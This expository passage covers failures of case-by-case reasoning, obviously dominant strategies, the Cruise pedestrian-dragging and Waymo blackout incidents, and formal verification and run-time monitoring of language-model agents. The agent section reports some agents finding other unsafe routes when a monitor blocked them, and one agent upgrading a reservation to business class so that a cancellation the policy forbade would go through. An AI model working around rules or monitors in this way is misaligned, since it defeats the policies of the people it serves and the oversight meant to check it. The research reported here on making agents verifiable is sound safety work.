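Niederle and Vespa survey experiments on what they call failures of contingent thinking, in which people miss the most profitable choice because they do not work through the possible cases correctly. In an experiment published in 2014, Esponda and Vespa separated this difficulty from that of drawing conclusions from evidence. Each participant voted with two computers on whether a hidden ball was red or blue, and earned money if the majority was right. The computers' votes depended on the ball's colour. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a fixed probability and red otherwise.

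A participant's vote changes the result only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only when the ball is blue. The best vote is therefore always blue, even if the ball is much more likely to be red. Many participants missed this when they voted at the same time as the computers. Far more voted correctly after seeing that the computers had disagreed. Participants could draw the right conclusion from a split vote when they saw one, but did not think to imagine one.

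In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) asked how much of the difficulty comes from having several cases to consider, and how much from not knowing which case is real. In their problem, a buyer offers a price for a firm without knowing its value. The owner knows the value and sells only if the price is at least that high. The firm is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner.

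Suppose the firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120. An offer of 20 succeeds only if the firm is worth 20, in which case it is worth 30 to the buyer, for a profit of 10. An offer of 120 always succeeds, but the buyer loses 90 if the firm is worth 20 and gains 60 if it is worth 120. The average profit is 5 for the low offer and −15 for the high one. An offer of 50 is worse than an offer of 20, because it also succeeds only if the firm is worth 20, and the buyer pays 30 more.

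In the other version, both firms exist, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and the buyer sends the same price to each. The low offer earns 10 in total and the high one loses 30. These totals are just twice the averages in the first version, so a buyer who cares only about average profit has exactly the same calculation to do. Martinez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, in *Online Appendices for “Failures in Contingent Reasoning”*, break down the prices that participants offered:

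| Price offered | One firm, value unknown | Two firms, values known |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the lower value | 42.7% | 53.9% |
| Between the two values | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Equal to the higher value | 21.3% | 17.2% |

The middle row is the most informative, because a price between the two values is a mistake whatever the buyer thinks about risk. Removing the uncertainty made such prices a third less common. The difference persisted with practice. In the last ten rounds, 43% of prices equalled the lower value with one firm and 56% with two.

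*Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this advantage the "Power of Certainty". Uncertainty explains only part of the problem, since nearly half the prices still differed from the lower value when nothing was uncertain. People also had trouble with the cases, even though there were only two.

### Obviously dominant strategies

If people find it hard to work through cases, a designer can try to make the right choice recognisable without doing so. The economist Shengwu Li gave a precise account of when this is possible in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is dominant if no other does better, whatever the other players do. Checking this normally means comparing the strategy with each alternative case by case. Li calls a strategy *obviously* dominant if it passes a much cruder test. At every point where a player might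 first depart from it,

worst outcome of following the strategy ≥ best outcome of departing from it.

Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who cannot reason case by case can still recognise it as dominant.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $10 to Ann. Bidding $10 is a dominant strategy, and comparing it with a bid of $12 takes three cases:

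- If the highest rival bid is below $10, Ann wins with either bid and pays the same price.
- If it is between $10 and $12, she gets nothing by bidding $10, but by bidding $12 she wins and pays more than the item is worth to her.
- If it is above $12, she loses with either bid.

A bid of $12 is never better than a bid of $10 and is sometimes worse. But someone who compares only the worst outcome of bidding $10, which is to win nothing, with the best outcome of bidding $12, which is to win the item for almost nothing and gain nearly $10, would not see this. Bidding $10 is therefore dominant but not obviously dominant.

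In an ascending-clock auction, the price starts low and rises steadily. Bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. If the item is worth $10 to Ann, her best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches $10, then leave. At $6, she gains nothing by leaving, and she can't lose money by staying if she plans to leave at $10. At $10, she again gains nothing by leaving, and if she stays longer she can only break even or lose money. At each price she compares two outcomes and doesn't need to think about what her rivals will do.

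If each bidder values the item the same in both auctions and plays the best strategy, the same person wins at the same price. Yet in Li's experiment, people came closer to the dominant strategy in the clock auction. He found a larger difference in a game in which four people shared out four money prizes in a random order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists of the prizes, 36% of games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had listed the prizes from largest to smallest, compared with 7% when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

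The result for auctions may have less to do with obvious dominance than Li thought. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated his experiment in *Obviousness around the clock* (2022) and added auctions between the sealed-bid and clock formats. People bid better when they watched a rising price after submitting a sealed bid, and better again when they could also see rivals drop out. Letting them decide while the price rose, the step that makes the strategy obviously dominant, had no significant effect of its own. The clock format still improved bidding, but possibly because it helped people understand the auction and learn from it.

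### Plans that a reviewer can check at each step

Few real plans pass Li's test if the reviewer counts every drawback and benefit. At Three Mile Island, leaving the emergency pumps on could at worst have filled the cooling system with water and made its pressure hard to control. If the reactor really did have too much water, turning the pumps down could have returned everything to normal. Leaving them on therefore fails the test, although it was a much better rule. It was better only because running short of water was so much more harmful, which the test misses because it compares only the worst outcome of one choice with the best outcome of the other.

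The test is easier to pass if the specification has only two outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable. A strong plan always ends acceptably, so no departure from it can do better. The reviewer first has to know that the plan is strong, and an invariant helps with this. In the clock auction, Ann can leave at any price up to $10 without losing money, so she knows she is safe without predicting the rest of the auction. The designer of a plan can similarly make sure that a safe way out exists at the start and remains after every step, so that the reviewer can check one step at a time.

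But such a plan may have to give up good options, as the robot car does when it waits outside the junction. Some tasks also have no suitable design. Li showed that top trading cycles, a well-known method for exchanging goods without money, cannot in general be turned into a procedure with obviously dominant strategies, even though telling the truth is a dominant strategy under the method.

Presenting branches in certain ways can help a reviewer who has to consider several of them. Esponda and Vespa's results suggest telling the reviewer that a particular branch has happened. "The valve is stuck open and the light is off; what does the plan do now?" is easier to answer than a question about whether the plan handles misleading lights. Martinez-Marquina and colleagues' results suggest describing the cases as things that all happen, such as ten flights where the intruder turns on three and flies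 straight on seven. Tversky and Shafir's remedy was to have people decide what they would choose under each outcome before making the overall decision. All three methods work only for branches that somebody has thought of.

### Expert reviewers with tools

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and many had little reason to concentrate. Broekaert and colleagues paid a flat 90 cents for a task about imaginary money, and 297 of the 1,119 people in their larger experiment failed a hidden test of attention. A professional who reviews plans has more time, knows the subject and can write things down. An engineer with a model checker doesn't have to imagine the cases. A computer compared ACAS X's table with a proof, so that check didn't depend on a person staying alert.

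Such tools therefore work well against the mistakes in the voting and company-buying experiments, where all the cases followed from the rules. They help less with the mistake in the fault-tree experiment, because a checker covers only the cases in its world model, and a person usually decides what goes into the model. Remote Agent's deadlock, for example, was in code that the 1997 model did not include.

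Of the people in these experiments, the mechanics were the most like expert reviewers, and they missed about half of the adjustment on a problem they dealt with every day. They were working from memory. With repair records, they could have counted how often cars fail to start because of the ignition, and a reviewer of a familiar kind of plan can similarly count failures in accident reports. A new kind of plan may have no such records.

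A simple precaution is for the reviewer to list what could go wrong before reading the plan, then compare that list with the plan's branches. The plan's categories can't influence a list made beforehand. This matters more when the planner is more capable than the reviewer, because the reviewer may then assume that a missing branch was not worth including.

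## Driverless cars: the Cruise dragging and the Waymo blackout

Even an expert who lists possible failures before reading a plan may leave out the ones that sound far-fetched. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have kept track of her. Two years later, a power cut in the same city left Waymo taxis standing at dark traffic lights, although Waymo had foreseen dark lights and programmed its cars to deal with them.

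In both cases, much of the harm came from a fallback. The Cruise car moved when it should have stayed where it was, and Waymo's cars failed to move.

### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

The most detailed account of the Cruise crash is by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed it, partly redacted, with a California regulator. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light, the Cruise car in the lane nearer the kerb. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. This timeline combines Exponent's findings with Koopman's reconstruction, and counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

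| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
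| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It registers a fault in its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car could have avoided her only by braking at the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman is more critical, noting that nearly five seconds before the impact, the car's predictions showed that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. The planning software checked whether either of them would cross the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other.

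Exponent and Koopman agree about what followed. According to Exponent, an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the car responded to a collision. In many cases it pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car had taken the impact and how severe the impact seemed. Pulling over has advantages after a minor scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance.

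If the software had classified this collision as a front impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. The software determined the point of impact from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could barely detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and had the car pull over.

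The car's software also no longer classified the object as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person. It therefore allowed for having hit someone, but its estimate of her position was wrong.

A second error, in the car's map, contributed. The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to the outermost lane, where it already was. But the map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. With the correct label, the car would already have met the location requirement when it came to rest.

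The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a rule meant for mechanical faults. Her body made one rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault that required a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

### Choosing an action before the facts are clear

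Pulling over was a sensible response to the collision the software had recorded. In the introduction's terms, the belief state should have included at least two possibilities: the person was beside the car, or the person was in front of it or underneath. Staying still was acceptable in both cases, but pulling over was acceptable only if the person was beside the car. The software ruled out the other possibility on the evidence of one leg. Reactor operators adopted symptom-based procedures so that their most urgent actions would not depend on this kind of diagnosis.

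Staying still is also risky, because another driver may hit the car or a wheel may be resting on the person, as one was when the Cruise car finally stopped. But it leaves time to find out more. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping and was already pulling over. Emergency crews later asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

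Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff. He also proposes that the car must not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, is unambiguous. A reviewer could write this condition into the specification. Such a fallback aims for a stable stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects to the name because the standard that defines it does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. He suspects that Cruise made its cars quick to move because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticized for blocking streets.

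All 950 copies of Cruise's driverless software had the same defect. Cruise wrote an update that it says would have kept the car where it was on 2 October. By the time it wrote the update, California had suspended its driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation with an *ODI Resume* (2025), which records that Cruise had since ceased business.

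### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On that Saturday a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

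Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

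Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the area. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. Waymo says that some of the stops were not at dark signals, because the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and that some of the cars its staff retrieved were parked out of the way.

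*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the same evening from the city's side. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy to record many others. Dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo cars also got in the way of fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation, and held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

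Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension was a fleet-wide fallback, but it only stopped new rides. Cars already on the street still had to get through the same junctions or wait for someone to collect them.

The hotline was supposed to help when a car was in the way, but it was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls in one afternoon without an effective response.

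### Many cars on the same branch

A test of one car at one dark signal would have found little wrong, because the car would have stopped, sent a request, received an answer within seconds and driven on. The trouble began when many cars sent requests at the same time.

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and enough remote workers to help 20 at a time. On a normal day, each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. An average of eight cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it less than 0.01% of the time. In a blackout, the share rises to 10% for every car at once, so about 80 cars need help and about 60 have to wait. If requests keep arriving faster than the workers can answer them, the queue keeps growing.

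The calculation for a normal day assumes that the cars run into trouble independently. A blackout breaks that assumption because it affects all the cars for the same reason. The reactor analysts had added a path to their event tree for a loss of electric power because it would disable several safety systems together. In San Francisco, the blackout overloaded the remote workers and the hotline on the same evening. Identical software makes this worse because the cars all follow the same rule about when to stop and ask, whereas human drivers at a dark junction hesitate to different degrees.

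Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble started, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. This fits Waymo's account that the cars recognised most dark signals correctly. But software and management are hard to separate here, because the rule that made the cars wait was part of the software, and whether it was a good rule depended on how many people were available to answer.

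In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests for help can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help should count as fully able to handle its own fallback.

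### What changed in 2026

Axios]' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a regulators' conference on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later. By then it had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff could react sooner. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they ask for confirmation less often.

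The second change shortens the queue by removing some of the checks. Waymo had introduced them because a human might catch a mistake, so the cars now go through more junctions without human confirmation. Whether this is safer depends on how often the humans answered no, and Waymo doesn't give that figure in either of its accounts.

At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had also given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritising problems. The city's agencies want more, and in its comments SFMTA asks the commission to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with the city and revise them as the fleets grow.

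Cars continued to get stuck together in other circumstances. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service. When more storms were on the way, Waymo stopped service in advance. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that this pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no fixed end.

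Stopping the whole fleet in advance keeps it off a branch it handles badly, and is easy for a reviewer to understand. But it works only for events someone can forecast, which excludes earthquakes and most power cuts.

Several copies can also make the same active mistake. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a highway near San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The state barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones.

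### Why mileage does not settle rare branches

By the time of the blackout, Waymo had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. As with the reactors, such a record is much better evidence about everyday conditions than about branches of the plan that are rarely used.

Suppose a plan fails with probability *p* each time it enters a certain branch, independently of other visits. The chance of *n* visits without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

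(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For a branch that arises once in a million trips, the rule gives:

| Visits without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|
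| 10 | 26% | 10 million |
| 100 | 3% | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 billion |

Showing that the plan fails on such a branch less than once in 1,000 visits therefore takes about 3 billion trips. According to Fortune, Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025. At that rate, 3 billion trips would take over 200 years. One year would include about 14 visits to the branch, and even if all of them went well, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%. A single failure would raise the number of visits needed from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

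A fleet can easily drive millions of miles without revealing a defect like Cruise's. After the crash, Cruise estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company said it had driven over five million miles in total by then. At the estimated rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision is between 61% and 95%. Driving that distance without one would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 1.7 million miles. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100 million would have taken 300 million miles without such a collision.

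These figures also assume that the visits are independent and that the plan and the conditions stay the same. The 7,000 dark signals show why independence matters. If every crossing had gone well and each counted as a separate trial, the upper bound would be about one failure in 2,300 crossings. But all the crossings took place during one blackout, with one group of remote workers. The day was therefore a single trial of whether the fleet could cope with a large blackout, and the fleet failed. The earlier outages tested an easier case.

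Software updates cause a similar problem. An update that changes how a car behaves on a rare branch makes earlier visits to that branch weaker evidence, even if nothing else changes. The count of visits may have to start again, although engineers can argue from the code that a particular change does not matter.

### Scenario tests and targeted simulation

One reply to this argument is to stop waiting for the branch to occur. On a closed track, engineers can switch off the traffic lights, or put a dummy on the road in front of the car, as often as they like. The risk per trip then separates into two parts:

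risk per trip = chance of entering the branch × chance of failing once there

Engineers can use records of power cuts or accidents to estimate how often a branch arises, and tests to estimate how often the plan fails when it does. If the branch arises once in a million trips and 3,000 independent tests produce no failure, the estimated upper bound on the risk is one failure in a billion trips. Reaching the same bound by observing ordinary trips would take 3 billion of them without a failure.

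This works only if the tests resemble what happens on the road. "A pedestrian lands in front of the car" covers many situations, which differ in the pedestrian's position and posture, the car's speed and angle, the light and the nearby traffic. Six features with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations. If the tests always use a dummy lying flat, 3,000 successes are little evidence of how the car would handle a person with one leg raised towards the next lane.

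A simulator can run far more combinations, and engineers can make it concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose a certain posture occurs in one collision in 10,000. It would probably not appear in 1,000 simulated collisions drawn at random. The engineers can instead use it in half the runs, or about 500, and then count each failure with that posture as 1/5,000 of a failure, because the simulator produced the posture 5,000 times too often. This technique, called importance sampling, can give a good estimate of a very low failure rate from a modest number of runs. The estimate's accuracy depends on the one-in-10,000 figure, which the engineers have to get from another source.

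The simulator must also reproduce the weakness that causes the failure. If the simulated lidar had a clear view of the road just in front of the bumper, the software would correctly record a front impact and the car would stay where it was. The test would pass without revealing the real sensor's blind spot. Similarly, a simulator that takes its streets from the car's own map will have the same errors about where the lane ends, so the test won't reveal them.

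Cruise ran extensive simulations and searched its past driving data only after the crash. The work took about three weeks and produced the estimate of one collision in 10 million to 100 million miles. By then Cruise's staff knew what kind of failure to look for, as did the engineers who found Remote Agent's deadlock within a weekend. An adversarial search, like the one that found KataGo's weakness, can look for bad conditions that nobody has identified, but only among those the simulator can vary.

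For a failure like Waymo's, the simulation has to include the whole fleet, the remote workers, the hotline and the streets that waiting cars block. Engineers can raise the share of cars that need help until the queue starts to grow, then ask what might push the share that high, so they don't have to start by listing every possible cause of a surge in requests. In the example with 800 cars and 20 places for help, the limit is 2.5%, whether the cause is a blackout, a flood or a fireworks display. An outsider could make a rough version of this calculation from the ratio of remote workers to cars, but Waymo declined to disclose that ratio at the March hearing, according to SFCTA.

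## Language-model agents: verifying a plan before it runs

Waymo and Cruise could test one driving policy for months before relying on it. A language-model agent, a language model that can operate software tools, usually writes a new plan for each request, so any check of that plan has to happen after it is written and before the agent's first action. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically checks the plan at this point, then checks each action again as the agent carries out the plan.

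### A cancellation plan that omits a check

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. The airline has two rules for this example. The agent must first confirm that the customer has not already flown any of the flights, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. The agent drafts this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked.
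3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan reads well, but it has no step that checks whether the customer has flown. A reviewer has to notice that this step is missing, and most people failed to notice what was missing from the pruned fault trees.

In Soteria, the agent writes its plan in a small programming language, as a set of states joined by transitions. Each transition can call at most one tool and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take that transition. The plan here has two guards, "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", and can end in "done" or "not permitted".

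The specification has two parts. Each tool has a contract, which gives the conditions that must hold before a call and what will be true afterwards. Policy rules cover the order of calls and the data that passes between them. The rule about flown flights says:

for every call that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none.

### Checking every path

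For each state *s*, the verifier works out a condition Σ(*s*) that describes everything the agent could know on arrival. It starts with the customer's request and moves forward through the plan:

Σ(*s*′) = the "or", over all transitions into *s*′, of [Σ(*s*) and the guard and the result of the action]

This is much like updating a belief state. Paths that meet at a state share one condition, so the verifier need not list them separately. A plan with 20 yes/no forks that each rejoin before the next has 2^20 paths but only 20 forks to examine. Dafny, the program that proves the combined conditions, can still fail to finish if they become too complicated.

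Soteria uses these conditions to check three properties:

- **Tool conditions.** Whenever the agent reaches a call, the tool's requirements must hold. In symbols, Σ(*s*) and the guard must imply the tool's precondition.
- **No dead ends.** Σ(*s*) must imply that at least one guard is true, so the agent can always continue. If the agent had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", it would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old. The verifier also rejects plans with states that the agent can never reach.
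- **Rule compliance.** The verifier keeps a symbolic record of the calls along each path and tests every rule against it at each ending.

The draft plan passes the first two checks and fails the third. On the path to "done", the record contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights. The path to "not permitted" contains no cancellation, so the rule holds there. Soteria therefore rejects the plan and reports which rule failed. The agent then revises the plan and tries again, up to eight times. It can fix the problem by adding the missing check after the lookup, with a refusal if any flight has been flown.

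A plan that refused every request would also satisfy both rules. As with the Minesweeper program, a safe plan may not get the job done. He, Desai and colleagues therefore measure completed tasks separately from broken rules.

### Results on 207 tasks

He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop and 43 involving files, documents and terminal commands. Agents using Soteria broke no rules. With the other methods they tested, the best result for any model on any group of tasks was 93% without a violation.

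The zero follows largely from the design, because Soteria also has a run-time monitor that enforces the rules the researchers used to count violations. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record of what the agent has done and blocks it if a rule would fail. To measure what each part contributes, the researchers added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. A task counts as successful in this table only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

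| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | Successful | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans too | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With run-time monitor too | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification alone thus raised compliance by only six percentage points on one model and two on the other. One possible reason is that Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified draft if none passes in the time allowed. Another is that the agent is itself a language model and can depart from even a thoroughly checked plan.

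The second reason probably explains most of the violations on GPT-5.4-mini. With reusable sub-plans, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan, yet a fifth of the tasks still had a violation when the monitor was off.

A sub-plan is a procedure, such as "cancel" or "refund", that Soteria has already verified and that a larger plan can call like a tool. To check the larger plan, the verifier needs only the sub-plan's contract, not its internal steps. Without sub-plans, only 38 of 60 planning rounds ended in a verified plan, and the typical plan had 11 states instead of 8. Agents without sub-plans also kept breaking rules on each new attempt, while agents with them mostly made syntax errors, which are easier to correct.

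The plan is still useful when the monitor blocks a call, because the agent can see which steps remain. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the shop tasks without violations, compared with 56% and 47% for the best alternatives. But on the tasks with files and documents, the four models succeeded only 9% to 19% of the time. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a monitor that uses no plan. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain in completed tasks is less certain than the gain in compliance.

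Soteria can also run in a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan. If the customer asked the agent to look up a second reservation during the cancellation, strict mode would block the lookup even though it breaks no rule, while the usual mode would allow it. Strict mode keeps the agent on branches the verifier has checked, but makes it less able to handle anything the plan left out.

### Hand-checked rules and tool descriptions

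A language model drafts Soteria's rules from the company's written policy, and people then correct them against the policy, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three groups of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. When He, Desai and colleagues audited their results, they found and fixed rules that were still missing or wrongly written.

An example from He, Desai and colleagues shows how a rule that looks correct can leave a gap. An agent running without Soteria upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The full airline policy allows business-class bookings to be cancelled, so the upgrade made the reservation eligible. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but their formal rule accepts any cancellation where an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm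 that nobody had flown and cancel. Soteria would count this as full compliance because it breaks none of the seven formal rules on cancelling and modifying reservations.

The proof also assumes that every tool does what its contract states. Soteria stops the task if a tool returns something that contradicts its contract, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that looks normal. Suppose the tool that checks for flown flights reads yesterday's data and reports none, although the customer flew this morning. The plan passes verification, the monitor approves the cancellation, and the agent cancels a reservation it should not. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in a similar way.

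Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, since its method requires plans without loops. As with knowledge-based programs, this restriction makes checking easier but limits what a single plan can do. The agent handles longer conversations by writing a new plan each time the customer replies, which is expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents on average, compared with 32 to 34 cents with the other methods.

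### Other verifiers and longer plans

Most work on verifying agents' plans deals with simpler plans than Soteria's. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies published since 2022, defines a plan as a finite, linear sequence of actions. VeriPlan, the checker for everyday plans from the introduction, also works on sequences without branches.

The survey finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature approach, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. This is a problem for long plans, because a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable result. Some rules also require a later action, such as Soteria's rule that an agent must read back any file it writes. A monitor that checks each call separately can stop a forbidden write, but it cannot make the agent read the file later. A plan verifier can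 reject a plan that omits the read.

Blocking actions can also leave an agent unable to finish. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". Soteria did much better on similar tasks, perhaps because a blocked agent had a plan to return to, though the two studies used different models and rules. Dantas and colleagues consider the evidence in their field thin, and they give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of their nine main claims, each based on only one or two studies.

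Researchers identify specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A mistranslation is hard to notice because the verifier still gives a definite answer, but about the wrong problem.

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) found that translating plans into formal models can make verification less accurate. They had GPT-5 translate written plans, then used a model checker to decide whether each plan reached its goal. The checker's verdicts were right 95.9% of the time, excluding the 6.9% of plans for which GPT-5 produced a model the checker could not read. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6% of the time and always gave an answer. Some of the formal models also passed the check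 without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

On these short linear plans, the formal check therefore added errors. Its one advantage is that a person can inspect the formal model and find where it differs from the plan. Soteria doesn't have to translate the plan, because the agent writes it in the formal language from the start, but it still has to translate the rules.

### Replanning leaves the later branches unwritten

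Many agents have no complete plan to verify. In a common design called ReAct, the model chooses one action, receives the result and then chooses the next. Other agents plan a few actions ahead and make a new plan when something unexpected happens. In both cases, the model works out the later branches only when it reaches them, so a person who approves the plan is approving its first few actions and trusting the model with the rest.

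In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent's actions turn out as it expected. Their agent plans up to five actions at a time and writes down what it expects to observe after each. After each action, a separate check compares the expected observation with the actual one. The agent continues if they match; otherwise it discards the remaining actions and plans again from its current situation.

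In one example, the agent expects to move a glass cup into an oven but receives feedback that the oven isn't open. If it ignored this feedback, it would switch on the oven with the cup still outside. Actions meant to gather information have no expected result, so the agent discards any later action in the batch that was chosen without the new information.

The method worked about as well as choosing one action at a time and used 29% to 35% less computing, measured in weighted tokens. But expectations were often wrong. In environments described in text, 67% of the checked observations matched expectations. In a household simulator where the agent saw images, only 29% did. The lower figure partly reflects errors by the checker, which is less reliable with images.

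These figures suggest that an agent may carry out little of an approved plan. If each of five actions matches its expectation independently, the chance that all five do is 0.67^5, or about 13%, in the text environments and 0.29^5, or about 0.2%, with images. A reviewer who approved all five would usually have approved some actions that the agent never carried out, and would not have seen their replacements.

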